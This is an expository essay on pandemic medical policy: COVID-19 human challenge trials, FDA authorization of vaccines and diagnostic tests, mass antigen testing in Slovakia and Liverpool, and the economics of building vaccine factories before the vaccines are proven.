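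The last part of that argument is weakest where challenge trials are most useful. A volunteer in a city full of infection gives up little safety by joining, but a field trial there will be quick, so a challenge trial is less useful. In a country that has nearly stopped the virus, a field trial may be impossible, but a volunteer who stayed at home would probably have avoided infection until a vaccine arrived. The case for a challenge trial there has to rest on consent and on the benefit to everyone else.

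The risk of death was small, and the estimates fell as data improved. In early figures from China, the death rate among infected young people was 0.03 percent. If all 250 volunteers in a trial became infected, that would mean about a 7 percent chance of at least one death. By the time British researchers submitted their plans for review, they could select people whose risk of death was 1 in 250,000, which would make the chance of a death among 250 infected volunteers 0.1 percent. Each person's chance of being hospitalized was 1 in 4,902.

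Long-term harm was harder to estimate. Critics objected that doctors knew too little about long COVID for volunteers to give informed consent, and that no reliable treatment existed for anyone who became seriously ill. Jessica Flanigan replied in Cato Unbound that ethics boards know no more than volunteers do about how each person should weigh such risks against the good of taking part. That is a fair answer to officials who think they know better than the volunteer, but it does not help volunteers who want to know the odds of long-term harm, since nobody knows them.

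Some people also doubted that results from healthy young volunteers would apply to everyone else. A vaccine that protects a healthy 25-year-old from drops of virus in the nose may not protect a frail 80-year-old from severe pneumonia. Eyal and colleagues planned to compare immune responses in the two groups. That requires knowing which immune response predicts protection. Researchers didn't know this in 2020, though a challenge trial might have helped them find out. Flanigan pointed out that researchers also carefully select and monitor volunteers in field trials. But the large COVID-19 field trials could include older people, and deliberately infecting them would be much harder to justify.

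Another worry was public trust. A single death in a challenge trial could put people off vaccines in general, and a lasting 10% fall in demand could wipe out the benefit of getting a vaccine a month sooner. Flanigan cites an international survey in which most people thought challenge trials were probably or definitely ethical, but we can't infer from this how they would react if a volunteer died. Rosenheck suggests that this risk mattered more to the NIH, a public body that depends on trust, than to a private firm. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH's infectious disease institute, called challenge trials a "Plan C or D."

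Evans (2020) raises a different objection in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, arguing that the benefit to society that justifies the risk to volunteers must be expected, not just possible. If a trial succeeds but nobody makes or distributes the vaccine, the volunteers took the risk for very little. This doesn't rule out challenge trials, but their supporters should multiply the lives an earlier vaccine could save by the chance that doses will reach people earlier. In poorer countries, that chance was low in 2021.

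### The British study

Britain was the only country to carry out a COVID-19 challenge study during the emergency. By May 2020, the head of the government's Vaccine Taskforce had asked for a group to explore the idea, and in October the government announced £33.6 million to produce the virus, reserve facilities and run a dose-finding study. The first volunteers entered the study on March 6, 2021, ten months after planning began and three months after Britain started vaccinating the public, and the last joined on July 8. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* (Trender, Hellyer and colleagues, 2024) reports that volunteers received up to £4,565 for their time and inconvenience, including at least 17 days in quarantine.

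The study was designed to find a dose for infecting volunteers, and it tested no vaccine. It shows how optimistic it was to expect a 30-day set-up, although the British team chose to move carefully and might have gone faster with earlier funding.

Killingley, Mann and colleagues, in *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge*, report on 36 volunteers aged 18 to 29. Staff put a tiny dose of virus into each volunteer's nose, a tenth of what a World Health Organization (WHO) advisory group had suggested. They began with three people and then added seven more. As a precaution, they gave the antiviral drug remdesivir to the six of these first ten who became infected. Two of the 36 already had antibodies, so the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Of the other 34, 18 became infected, which met the target of 50 to 70 percent, so the researchers did not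 need to raise the dose.

Nobody became seriously ill. Twelve of the infected volunteers had a disturbed sense of smell, and nine of them lost it completely for a time. After six months, five still noticed a problem, but tests could measure a loss in only one. The study also tracked infection precisely from its first days, which field studies usually miss because people seek a test only after they have symptoms or hear that a contact has the disease. Virus appeared in the throat within about two days, people without symptoms could carry as much of it as people who felt ill, and some still shed live virus 12 days after exposure.

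Another harm came to light later. Volunteers had taken computer tests of memory and reasoning before and after exposure. Trender and colleagues found that those who became infected scored slightly lower than those who did not, and the difference was still there a year later. None of them reported noticing any lasting problem. The result needs confirmation because the groups were small (18 infected and 16 uninfected people) and infection was not randomly assigned. Still, it gives some support to the critics who said that volunteers in 2021 could not know everything they were agreeing to.

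Researchers have since used the study to answer other questions. *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection* tracks immune cells in the infected volunteers. *Human SARS-CoV-2 challenge uncovers local and systemic response dynamics* analyzes individual cells from 16 of the participants, including some who never developed a lasting infection. A field trial could hardly study such people, because nobody would know they had been exposed to the virus.

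### Challenge trials in 2025 and 2026

*Human challenge models for vaccine development*, a 2025 meeting report, describes the British study as the only challenge study set up and run during a pandemic. Since then, more countries have been building the facilities in advance. Singapore, which had lacked suitable quarantine rooms, started a study with the delta variant of the coronavirus. In August 2026, MUSICC, an international consortium led by Imperial College London, was recruiting for its second coronavirus challenge study, with the aim of developing vaccines that block infection. *A Canadian first* (Chin, 2026) reported in September that researchers in Montreal and Halifax had begun Canada's first influenza challenge study, partly to prepare for future pandemics.

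Regulators remain cautious about challenge trials. *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies* (Kalimuddin, Waickman and colleagues, 2026) records a June 2025 discussion among experts, including officials from the Australian and European drug agencies. They would consider challenge results as part of an application, but agreed that such studies cannot yet replace large field trials for dengue. Their concerns included weakened laboratory viruses, unnatural routes of infection and rare side effects. But in 2016 the FDA licensed a cholera vaccine for travelers largely on the results of a challenge trial. Cholera suits the method well because doctors can treat it reliably.

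The dengue work also shows that a small trial can reveal when a vaccine may worsen disease. In one study, people who had received an experimental vaccine and were later exposed to a weakened dengue virus developed infection earlier and had worse symptoms than unvaccinated volunteers. Eyal and colleagues had proposed exposing people in small groups because of this danger, and researchers discovered it without first giving the vaccine to thousands of people.

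### The last weeks before authorization

Most of the debate about challenge trials was over months they might save, but field trials turned out not to need those months. There was still room to dispute the delay of several weeks after the vaccines had protected trial participants and before the public could get them.

In October 2020, the FDA told companies about its two-month safety requirement, and Pfizer's chief executive said the company expected to meet it in the third week of November. Pfizer did, and applied for authorization on November 20.

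Pfizer had meanwhile planned to first analyze the trial's results when 32 participants had caught COVID-19, but after discussions with the FDA it agreed to wait for at least 62 cases. From late October, while the discussions went on, its laboratory stored swabs from participants with symptoms without testing them. Testing resumed on November 4, the day after the US presidential election, and the total came to 94 cases. With a vaccine that was 95 percent effective and two groups of equal size, about 30 of the first 32 cases would have been in the placebo group, so the original plan would very probably have given a clear answer in October.

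Some critics thought the delay was political. Whatever the motive, it probably did not postpone authorization, because Pfizer would still have lacked the two months of safety data that the FDA required. Authorization could have come sooner only if the FDA had accepted less follow-up, perhaps for nursing home residents first, or if the typical volunteer had received a second dose earlier. Each day saved in starting the trial and enrolling volunteers would have brought the application forward by about a day, with no loss of evidence.

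Britain authorized the Pfizer vaccine on December 2 and gave the first doses on December 8, while the FDA did not authorize it until December 11. British regulators had been reviewing data in batches since October. FDA officials said their staff reanalyzed the raw data rather than relying on the company's summaries. The agency also held a public meeting on December 10, where outside advisers voted 17 to 4 in favor, with one abstention.

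The extra nine days did not change the decision. At an estimated 1,800 lives a day, having both American vaccines nine days sooner would have saved about 16,000 lives, or 2,000 if the estimate is eight times too high. The public meeting may have persuaded some people to accept the vaccine, and the wait let the FDA learn from Britain's first days of use, when two health workers had severe allergic reactions. But the agency could have had much of this benefit without the delay. It announced the December 10 meeting on the day Pfizer applied, though it had known the likely application date for five weeks. It could have scheduled the meeting for late November and postponed it if the data came late.

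### Speed through preparation

The RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, shows that good organization can save a lot of time without making a trial less rigorous. Researchers at Oxford enrolled the first patient on March 19, 2020, nine days after drafting a plan. Britain's National Health Service already had research staff in hospitals across the country, and its chief medical officers urged doctors to enroll patients. The design kept the work light for overworked staff, who filled in a short online form. A computer assigned the treatment at random, and the researchers took much of the later information from routine health records.

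By June the trial had more than 11,000 patients. On June 16 the team announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. Among patients on ventilators, 29 percent of those who got the drug died within 28 days, compared with 41 percent of those who got usual care. Among patients who needed oxygen but no ventilator, 23 percent died with the drug and 26 percent without it. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit and may have done worse. In January WHO had advised against routine use of steroids. Doctors who followed that advice would have withheld a useful drug, while doctors who gave it to everyone might have harmed the mildest cases. The team could find out who should get the drug in three months because thousands of patients entered one large trial instead of many small ones.

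Uganda had a harder problem, because Ebola outbreaks can end before a trial begins. In September 2022, Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a type of Ebola with no licensed vaccine. The first experimental doses arrived 79 days later, after the last patient had gone home, so researchers had no patients left whose contacts they could vaccinate. Afterward, Ugandan researchers and their international partners kept a trial plan ready and stored doses in the country.

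On January 30, 2025, Uganda declared another outbreak of Sudan virus, and vaccination in the trial began on February 3. Preparation had cut the wait from 79 days to four. Teams used ring vaccination, tracing each patient's contacts, and the contacts of those contacts, and offering them the vaccine. The outbreak ended in April after 14 confirmed and probable cases, far too few to measure how well the vaccine protects. Researchers cannot measure this with a challenge trial either, because the virus has killed about half of the people known to have caught it.

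## Approving tests: laboratory, antibody and home tests for COVID-19

The FDA was first too strict about COVID-19 tests and then, within a few weeks, too lax. In February 2020 it kept laboratories from using their own tests while the only official one was faulty, and in March it let companies sell antibody tests almost unchecked. It did not let Americans buy a home test without a prescription until December.

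### One authorized test

Before the pandemic, a hospital or university laboratory could normally devise a test and use it on its own patients without asking the FDA. The agency claimed authority over these laboratory-developed tests but seldom enforced it. The emergency declaration gave vaccines and drugs a faster route to patients, but as Rinehart explains, it also meant that a laboratory needed an emergency use authorization for a test it could otherwise have just started using.

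On February 4, the FDA authorized a PCR test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), one day after receiving the complete application. The CDC usually gets samples of a new virus before anyone else, and the FDA expected the CDC's test to cover the country's early needs. On February 10, the CDC reported that ten public health laboratories could not get one component of the test to work, and by February 12 the number had risen to 26.

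The HHS Office of Inspector General (2022), the federal health department's watchdog, found in *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* that the FDA dealt with the CDC and not with the laboratories using the CDC's test, so it learned from news reports how few of them were testing. When the FDA asked on February 21, the CDC replied that only seven public health laboratories were using the test, but that these and the CDC's own laboratories in Atlanta were enough. An FDA official went to the CDC and concluded that the test's design was sound and that contamination during manufacturing had spoiled the kits. The faulty component was a precaution in case the virus mutated, and the test worked without it. On February 26, sixteen days after the first complaint, the FDA let laboratories leave it out.

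On February 24, the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked the FDA to let some of its members use their own tests. The agency agreed on February 29 and gave the same permission to any laboratory qualified for complex testing. These laboratories could start once they had validated their tests and notified the FDA, and then had 15 business days to apply for authorization. Seven did so within a week, 65 by late March and 245 by May 11. The CDC had begun shipping replacement kits on February 28, according to MedTech Dive.

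Lawyers who advise test companies blame the FDA for the lost weeks. FDA Law Blog's *All Too Few (Two Year Version) or Where Have All the COVID Tests Gone?* (2022) argues that the agency had discouraged laboratories from developing their own tests, so no alternative existed when the CDC's test failed. Any laboratory could have applied for authorization, but many did not know that. Applicants also needed virus samples to prove that their tests worked, and most developers had little access to samples until mid-to-late March. That shortage would have held many laboratories back whatever the rules were, though a few qualified to handle live virus could get samples in February.

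If the FDA had adopted its February 29 policy when the complaints began, those few could have started up to 19 days sooner. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows about eightyfold in 19 days. More testing would have let officials see that growth, though it would not have stopped it.

The new policy did allow some flawed tests. Of the first seven laboratories to use it, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three others had problems with design or validation. The FDA later found such problems in 82 of 125 applications it analyzed from laboratories. Nobody knows how many patients got wrong results. But the FDA's review of the CDC test had not prevented contamination either, because reviewers assessed the test's design and the fault arose in manufacturing. The agency later sent the same reference material to every developer of a molecular test, so that users could compare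 the tests directly.

### Antibody tests

An antibody test checks the blood for signs of a past infection and cannot diagnose a current one. On March 16, the FDA said that developers could sell these tests without authorization if they validated them, notified the agency and included certain information. CNN reported that the tests had to carry a warning that the FDA had not reviewed them. The agency wanted its reviewers to concentrate on diagnostic tests and expected researchers to use antibody tests mainly to estimate how far the virus had spread.

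Fierce Biotech reported that 37 manufacturers had come forward within two weeks and 164 by the end of April. Some of their tests performed badly, and some sellers falsely claimed that their tests could diagnose COVID-19 or had FDA approval.

Even a fairly good antibody test gives many people false positives when few have had the disease. Suppose 5 percent of a city has had the virus, and the test is correct for 90 percent of those people and 95 percent of everyone else. Among 1,000 people tested, 45 get a correct positive result and about 48 get a false one. More than half of the people who test positive have therefore never had the virus, and they may take risks because they think they have some immunity.

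On May 4, the FDA told commercial manufacturers to apply for authorization within ten business days or stop distributing their tests. Only 12 of the tests on the market had been reviewed by then. Companies could keep selling while their applications were pending, but the National Cancer Institute was now checking the tests in its own laboratories. Two-thirds of the applications that went through this check lacked adequate performance data. By early 2021, the FDA had rejected 225 tests, sent warning letters to 15 companies and put 88 foreign firms on an import watch list, according to Quartz.

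The FDA officials responsible, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine in February 2021 that the March policy on antibody tests "was flawed." The February policy for laboratories had also allowed tests to be used before review, but only from qualified laboratories and with a deadline for applying. The antibody policy had no deadline and was open to any company. Antibody tests were also less urgent. A positive result was not a reason for a patient to isolate or a doctor to begin treatment, so in the terms of the waiting rule, each day's delay did little harm.

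### Home tests

The only home test for an infectious disease that Americans could buy before 2020 was for HIV, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors wider testing. The test's maker had waited from 2005 to 2012 for approval. The FDA knew the test was less accurate than laboratory tests but concluded from a formal risk analysis that wider access would do more good than the errors would do harm. The agency therefore already had a way to compare an imperfect test with no test.

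The FDA published a template for COVID-19 antigen test applications on May 11, 2020, and one for home tests on July 29. By Rinehart's account, a home test had to detect more than 90 percent of the infections a laboratory test found and give a negative result to more than 99 percent of uninfected people. The company also had to observe 100 people using the test, half on themselves and half on someone else. The FDA warned companies that combining these observations with the accuracy trial was risky, because confusing instructions could make both fail.

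Many experts doubted the whole idea. Jennifer Nuzzo, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins, warned in August 2020 that people would base serious decisions on results that were hard to interpret. Brett Giroir of the federal health department said the country would not beat the virus by "shotgun testing everybody, all the time."

The FDA authorized the first COVID-19 test for home use, which required a prescription, on November 17, 2020. On December 15, it authorized a home antigen test from Ellume, an Australian company, for sale without a prescription. Abbott's BinaxNOW, which Rinehart names as the first antigen test to reach the home market, was authorized a day later and required a prescription. Abbott got over-the-counter authorization on March 31, 2021. By then the FDA had agreed to let tests that worked well in people with symptoms be sold for repeated use by people without symptoms, with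 further studies to follow.

### What counts as a missed infection

The FDA judged antigen tests against PCR, which can detect about 1,000 copies of the virus's genetic material per milliliter. An antigen test needs about 100,000, but laboratories find little or no live virus in samples with fewer than a million. Larremore, Wilder and colleagues (2021), in *Test sensitivity is secondary to frequency and turnaround time for COVID-19 screening*, argue that either test should therefore catch most people while they are infectious. Early in an infection, the virus multiplies so fast that PCR detects it perhaps a day before an antigen test does. Late in an infection, PCR still detects viral material in people who can no longer infect anyone, so an antigen test that misses them does little harm.

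A delay in getting results, however, matters a great deal. In one of their simulated infections, a person takes a test two days after the amount of virus peaks. By then, 35 percent of the transmission they would cause without isolating has already happened. If the result is instant and they isolate, they prevent the other 65 percent. If it takes two days, another 34 percent happens while they wait, and isolating prevents only 31 percent.

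A simpler example shows how sensitivity, frequency and speed combine. Suppose people are equally infectious on each of six days, PCR can detect the infection from one day before that, and an antigen test works only during the six days. Everyone who tests positive isolates at once, and nobody else does. With an antigen test every three days, the first test in the infectious period comes on average 1.5 days in, with 4.5 infectious days left. If the test detects 80 percent of infections, isolation prevents an average of 3.6 of those days per infected person. The next test catches some of the infections the first one missed and prevents about another quarter of a day, for a total of 64 percent of the infectious period.

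| Test | Infections detected per test | How often | Wait for result | Infectious time spent in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCR | 98% | Weekly | 2 days | 29% |
| PCR | 98% | Weekly | None | 56% |
| Antigen | 80% | Weekly | None | 34% |
| Antigen | 80% | Every 3 days | None | 64% |
| Antigen | 60% | Every 3 days | None | 51% |

PCR is clearly better if its results are as quick and people take it as often, but laboratories could rarely manage that. *SARS-CoV-2 screening* describes how English laboratories fell behind in April 2020 when the government began testing large numbers of people without symptoms in residential facilities. In its model, ordering more tests than a laboratory could process prevented fewer infections than staying just under capacity.

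*Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies to Permit the Safe Reopening of College Campuses in the United States* models a 5,000-student campus over an 80-day semester and finds similar results. It predicts 243 infections if students are screened every two days with a test that detects only 70 percent of cases, and 1,118 if they are screened weekly with a test that detects 90 percent. David Paltiel and Rochelle Walensky, who co-wrote the paper, had warned in 2006 that home HIV tests might undermine confidence in testing.

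Testing so often produces many false positives. The campus model assumes that 2 percent of uninfected students test positive each time. With 10 infected students on the first day, a campus that tested everyone would find 7 of them and wrongly tell about 100 others that they were infected. Most of those people can be released from isolation after a quick second test, but without one, people would soon stop volunteering for the program. This supports the FDA's strict limit on false positives more than its limit on missed infections.

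Larremore and colleagues also modeled an outbreak that had already reached 4 percent of the population. Testing three-quarters of people every three days reduced further infections by 88 percent, even when one swab in ten failed. The model assumes that people who test positive isolate and that those who refuse tests are distributed randomly. In reality, people who refuse tests often live and socialize together, so the virus can spread among them.

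The British challenge study later gave some support from real infections. It calculated that twice-weekly antigen tests could detect an infection before 70 to 80 percent of the live virus had appeared.

### Mass testing in Slovakia and Liverpool

Slovakia tried to test almost its whole population in the fall of 2020. After a pilot in four counties, it held a national round on October 31 and November 1, then a further round a week later in the 45 counties with the most infections. People who tested positive had to quarantine with their households, and those who refused a test had to stay at home. In all, about 5.3 million antigen tests found some 50,000 infections.

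*The impact of population-wide rapid antigen testing on SARS-CoV-2 prevalence in Slovakia* (Pavelka et al., 2021) found that the share of people testing positive fell by 58 percent in one week in 45 Slovak counties. The government had tightened other restrictions at the same time, and there was no comparable untested region. In the team's model, restrictions alone could not produce so fast a fall, but it could be reproduced if whole households quarantined after a positive test. The result is therefore evidence for testing combined with compulsory quarantine. Infections were rising again by December.

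From November 6, 2020, Liverpool offered voluntary antigen tests to everyone without symptoms, at first with the army's help. Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of community asymptomatic rapid antigen testing on covid-19 related hospital admissions*, compared the city with a weighted mix of other English areas that had similar COVID-19 hospital admissions beforehand. Admissions in Liverpool were 43 percent lower than expected in the first four weeks and 25 percent lower over the whole period to January 2. England was in lockdown for most of the first four weeks. Restrictions then varied by area, and the researchers adjusted for this. An effect this large is surprising for a voluntary program. The attention the program brought may also have made people in Liverpool more careful, and the comparison could not separate that effect from the effect of testing.

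Evidence from the city also supported both sides of the accuracy dispute. The antigen test detected only 28 of the 70 people who tested positive by PCR, but it detected 10 of the 11 who had the most virus.

### How many lives home tests could have saved

Michael Mina, an epidemiologist then at Harvard and one of Larremore's co-authors, was the best-known American campaigner for home tests. He later joined a company that sells home testing services. The claim that home tests could have saved 100,000 American lives comes from a model he built with three economists. According to Rinehart, the model showed that having rapid tests available from June 1 to the end of 2020 would have averted 117,000 deaths and added $395 billion to economic output.

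That is an advocate's estimate of what a very large program could have done. About 240,000 Americans died of COVID-19 in those seven months, so the tests would have had to prevent nearly half of the deaths. Testing every American once a week would take about 1.4 billion tests a month, and Abbott was aiming to make 50 million a month by October. Rinehart attributes the whole figure to the FDA's delay, but faster authorization alone could not have supplied the tests or made people isolate. A smaller supply could still have done much good in nursing homes and crowded workplaces, and the FDA is responsible for whatever part of that benefit its delay prevented.

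### Germany and Britain

Germany began with lax rules and tightened them. Until early 2021 it relied on European rules, under which manufacturers largely certified their own tests, and distributors imported whatever they could find. It approved its first tests for home use in February 2021 and set a higher standard in March, when it began to pay for mass testing. Rinehart counts 27 officially approved rapid tests in Germany by the end of April and six in the United States. In January 2022, during the omicron wave, a test cost about $3.90 in Germany and $16.66 in the United States, although these are online prices at the height of a shortage.

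Many of the rapid antigen tests sold early on in Germany were poor. In *Comparative sensitivity evaluation for 122 CE-marked rapid diagnostic tests for SARS-CoV-2 antigen*, Scheiblauer and colleagues (2021) evaluated 122 tests at the Paul Ehrlich Institute, a government laboratory. Twenty-six did not meet the lenient standard of detecting three-quarters of samples with plenty of virus. But the institute published its results, so buyers could avoid those tests while the good ones stayed on sale.

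In Britain the government bought the tests and had its own scientists at Porton Down evaluate them. In December 2020 the regulator temporarily permitted home use of a test made by Innova, a Californian company. From April 2021, anyone in England could order free tests to use twice a week.

### Which checks caught bad tests

The FDA was also overwhelmed. Its microbiology reviewers normally handle about 100 test applications a year, but in the spring of 2020 they received more than 100 a month. One lead reviewer estimated that 80 percent needed revision. In the inspector general's survey, 20 of 22 developers who already knew both the emergency and the ordinary procedures got authorization for their first COVID-19 test, compared with 64 of 159 newcomers.

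The FDA caused some of the burden itself. Until May 2020 it reviewed every application, however weak, and it did not finish its policy on priorities until October. It also revised one template six times in the first months. Some developers validated their tests on artificial samples, as the FDA then recommended, but had to repeat the work because the FDA wanted patient samples by the time it reviewed their data. Rinehart cites a reviewer who quit because applications he could have judged in days waited for officials above him.

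Two recalls show what the FDA was worried about. In June 2021, it told Americans to throw away Innova's test, which the company had distributed without authorization. The FDA said that some of the clinical data in Innova's application were identical to data from other manufacturers. A week later, after reviewing the evidence, British regulators let their own program keep using the same test, because they had Porton Down's results and did not depend on the company's. That October, Ellume began recalling its authorized home test because a manufacturing fault was causing false positives, and the recall eventually covered about 2.2 million tests. As with the CDC's kits, review before sale had missed a fault that arose in production. User reports and checks on finished batches are the way to find such faults.

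Independent laboratory evaluation has the best record. It exposed poor antibody tests in America and poor antigen tests in Germany, and it let Britain keep a useful test whose maker had lost credibility. It is also quick because one laboratory can run many products on the same samples.

Studying how well people could use a home test had some value too. At Porton Down, the Innova test detected 79 percent of infections when laboratory scientists used it, but only 58 percent when members of the public taught themselves to use it. Sharing these studies is a better remedy than abolishing them for diagnostic tests, as Rinehart wants Congress to do. In 2020 the FDA, the Gates Foundation and other partners tested self-swabbing once and let every company use the data, so manufacturers didn't have to repeat the work.

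The refusal of foreign trials is harder to defend. Germany approved a Roche home test in February 2021, but the FDA would not accept the European trial data and did not authorize the test until December. Another company gave up when it learned that its trial in India would not count. Rinehart himself sees some need for local trials, because tests designed for Brazil reportedly did worse in Germany, where the virus was rarer. But rarity mainly changes the share of positive results that are false, which officials can calculate without a new trial. The FDA also delayed tests meant for frequent use by requiring high sensitivity, judged against a laboratory test that people could not take every three days.

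### The rules by 2026

The United States made independent evaluation part of its system for approving tests in October 2021, when the National Institutes of Health and the FDA set up the Independent Test Assessment Program. The program tests products in government-run laboratories and helps companies with their applications. It is still running, and Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that the program had evaluated a newly authorized Roche test that detects syphilis, herpes and mpox from one swab in about 15 minutes.

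In September 2025, the FDA issued guidance on when it will tolerate unauthorized tests in an emergency, as GAO had urged three years earlier. FDA's *Consideration of Enforcement Policies for In Vitro Diagnostic Tests* (2025) lists four factors: how urgently people need tests, the benefits and risks of using unreviewed ones, whether authorized alternatives can meet demand, and what might limit the harm of false results, such as a manufacturer's experience, independent evaluation and a prompt application for authorization. The antibody policy of March 2020 lacked all three of these safeguards. The FDA may also weigh how long existing tests take to give results, and it says a less accurate antigen test may be useful because it is cheaper and easier to get. But the guidance is not binding and sets no deadline, so an official could follow it and still take 19 days to act on a faulty test.

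In 2026 the FDA also finalized advice on validating emergency tests with fewer laboratory experiments than before, according to RAPS's *FDA slashes number of analytical tests for IVDs used in public health emergencies*.

The courts have changed laboratories' legal position more than the FDA has. In August 2020 the health department stopped the FDA from requiring review of laboratory-developed tests, but it restored the requirement in November 2021. The FDA adopted a formal rule in 2024 to regulate these tests as medical devices. In March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule, holding that the agency had no such authority (Coen, Kelly and Rich, 2025, *The Future Of Lab-Test Regs After FDA Rescinds Rule*). CLP reported that the FDA formally withdrew the rule that September. The agency would now have a much weaker legal basis for holding laboratories back as it did in February 2020.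 Companies that sell home tests still need the FDA's permission despite the ruling.

The COVID-19 authorizations are ending. On June 30, 2026, the health department announced that the emergency declaration for medical devices, including tests, would end after 180 days (Rhoades and Valcarcel, 2026, *HHS Terminates COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorization Declarations*). Manufacturers that want to keep selling tests authorized under it will need ordinary approval or clearance.

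## Building vaccine factories before the vaccine is proven

When regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, companies had made enough doses for only a small part of the population. The shortage would have been far worse if companies had followed their normal practice of waiting until a vaccine has passed its trials before building commercial-scale production lines. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual gap between approval and large-scale vaccination at six months or more. At-risk manufacturing shortens that gap. It means building factories or making doses before knowing whether the product works, and accepting the loss if it fails.

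### Why companies build too little

Suppose a vaccine has a one-in-three chance of working, and a production line costs $10 for each course it can make in a year, where a course is all the doses one person needs. A company that waits for the trial results spends the $10 only if the vaccine works, while one that builds at once spends it either way, so building early costs an extra $6.67 per course on average. If the buyer has agreed to a fixed price and will take the doses whenever they come, the company gains nothing by building early.

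Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics*, estimated that having capacity ready three months sooner was worth about $1,000 to the public for each course of yearly capacity. A government should therefore pay the $10 to build early if the vaccine has more than about a 1 percent chance of working. Estimates of the lives saved by vaccines differ by roughly a factor of eight. If the benefit is eight times smaller, the threshold is still only about 7 percent.

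Companies also have too little reason to build on a large scale. Athey and colleagues describe a company with a contract to vaccinate a billion people at $40 each. It earns $40 billion whether it delivers in a month or a year, but delivering in a month takes twelve times the capacity. In most markets a company expands because a faster rival could take its customers, but during a shortage every company can sell all it makes. Much higher prices would have made expansion worthwhile, but political and social pressure held prices down, and many poor countries could not have paid the higher prices.

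### What the capacity was worth

Castillo and colleagues estimated that capacity for 3 billion courses a year, half of it ready in January 2021 and half in April, would bring benefits of $17.4 trillion over two years. That is about $5,800 for each course of yearly capacity, when governments were paying $6 to $40 a course. Because a line that makes one course a year can make nearly two in that period, the benefit per course produced is closer to $3,000, still far above the price.

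| Yearly capacity (courses) | Total benefit | Added by the last billion | Time to vaccinate 70% of people in rich countries | Time to vaccinate 70% of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $10.5 trillion | $10.5 trillion | 31.5 months | 66 months |
| 2 billion | $15.0 trillion | $4.5 trillion | 16.5 months | 33.7 months |
| 3 billion | $17.4 trillion | $2.4 trillion | 11.5 months | 23 months |
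| 4 billion | $18.8 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 9 months | 17.6 months |
| 5 billion | $19.7 trillion | $0.9 trillion | 7.5 months | 14.4 months |

In the model, the pandemic causes $1 trillion of harm a month worldwide, twice the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output, to allow for deaths, illness and lost schooling. Without vaccines, the harm over 24 months would be $24 trillion, and capacity for 3 billion courses would prevent nearly three-quarters of it. Countries vaccinate the people at greatest risk first, so covering a quarter of the population removes 40 to 60 percent of the harm, and covering 70 percent ends it entirely.

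That last assumption turned out to be wrong. Vaccinated people could still catch the virus and pass it on, and later variants caused large waves in countries where more than 70 percent of people were vaccinated. The model also assumes that the harm would have continued at the same rate for two years without vaccines, although people would have gained immunity from infection and found ways to work despite the virus. Factories fell short of the baseline too. In early 2021 they were producing at a rate of only 0.5 to 0.7 billion courses a year, the team notes in the *Supplementary Materials for Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*. Counting only lost output halves the benefit to $8.7 trillion. On the other hand, $1 trillion a month may be too low. The team calculated that extending one well-known estimate of American losses to the whole world would imply $3.5 trillion a month.

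A government deciding in early 2021 whether to pay for more capacity needed to know how much value the next billion courses would add, which is much less than the average. Castillo and colleagues estimated that value at $989 billion if the new lines were ready by April and $576 billion if they were ready by July. The lower figure is $576 a course, and even an eighth of that, $72, was well above the highest price governments were paying. It was harder to know whether anyone could build so much in a few months. Castillo and colleagues called the dates ambitious and suggested that governments ask companies for bids, which would at least have shown what was possible and at what price.

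### How many vaccines to back

Building early means paying for factories before anyone knows which vaccine will work, so governments back several. If each vaccine has a one-in-three chance of working and the outcomes are independent, the chance that five all fail is (2/3)⁵, or 13 percent, which leaves an 87 percent chance that at least one works. With ten vaccines, that chance rises to 98 percent.

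In practice, the same problem can cause several vaccines to fail. Every vaccine against the virus may fail, as has happened with HIV so far, or a new technology that several vaccines use may not work in people. The table keeps each vaccine's chance of success at one in three but adds shared causes of failure.

| Assumption | At least one success from 5 vaccines | From 10 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes are independent | 87% | 98% |
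| 10% chance that no vaccine can work | 81% | 89% |
| The same, and all use one technology with a 40% chance of failing | 54% | 54% |

In the bottom row, doubling the number of vaccines achieves almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining risk is that the technology itself fails or that no vaccine can work.

In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) modeled the vaccines under development in August 2020, allowing for the possibility that several would fail for the same reason. They assumed a 10 percent chance that no vaccine would work and a 20 percent chance that each established technology would fail. For mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for making a viral protein, they raised the technology risk to 40 percent because no approved vaccine had used the method. They gave each subtype of a technology a further 20 percent chance of failing, and each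 vaccine in phase 3 a 50 percent chance of failing for reasons of its own. A phase 3 vaccine made from inactivated virus, an established technology, therefore had a 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 29 percent, chance of success.

On these figures, the best five vaccines gave a 71 percent chance of at least one success and the best ten gave 82 percent. If their outcomes had been independent, the chances would have been 77 and 93 percent. In the model, an mRNA vaccine ranks third, ahead of a second inactivated-virus vaccine that is more likely to succeed on its own, because the mRNA vaccine is less likely to fail if the first two do.

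Ahuja and colleagues concluded that the United States should have backed 27 vaccines for about $55 billion. Its actual program backed six and, by Athey and colleagues' count, cost $18 billion. Half the recommended budget would have brought 91 percent of the net benefit, so the exact size of the program matters less than it may seem from this comparison.

The forecasts also look too pessimistic in hindsight. Four of the six American-backed vaccines eventually received US authorization and European regulators cleared another, while the model gave no vaccine more than a 29 percent chance of success. This comparison is a little unfair to the model, which counts a vaccine as a success only if its maker quickly reaches large-scale production, and Novavax did not get US authorization until July 2022. Athey and colleagues, who include several of the people behind the original recommendation, accept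 that the recommendation may have been too high and that officials may have had inside information about which vaccines would succeed. Some vaccines did fail, including one from the University of Queensland. Australia had ordered 51 million doses of it before its developers abandoned it because it caused false positives on HIV tests.

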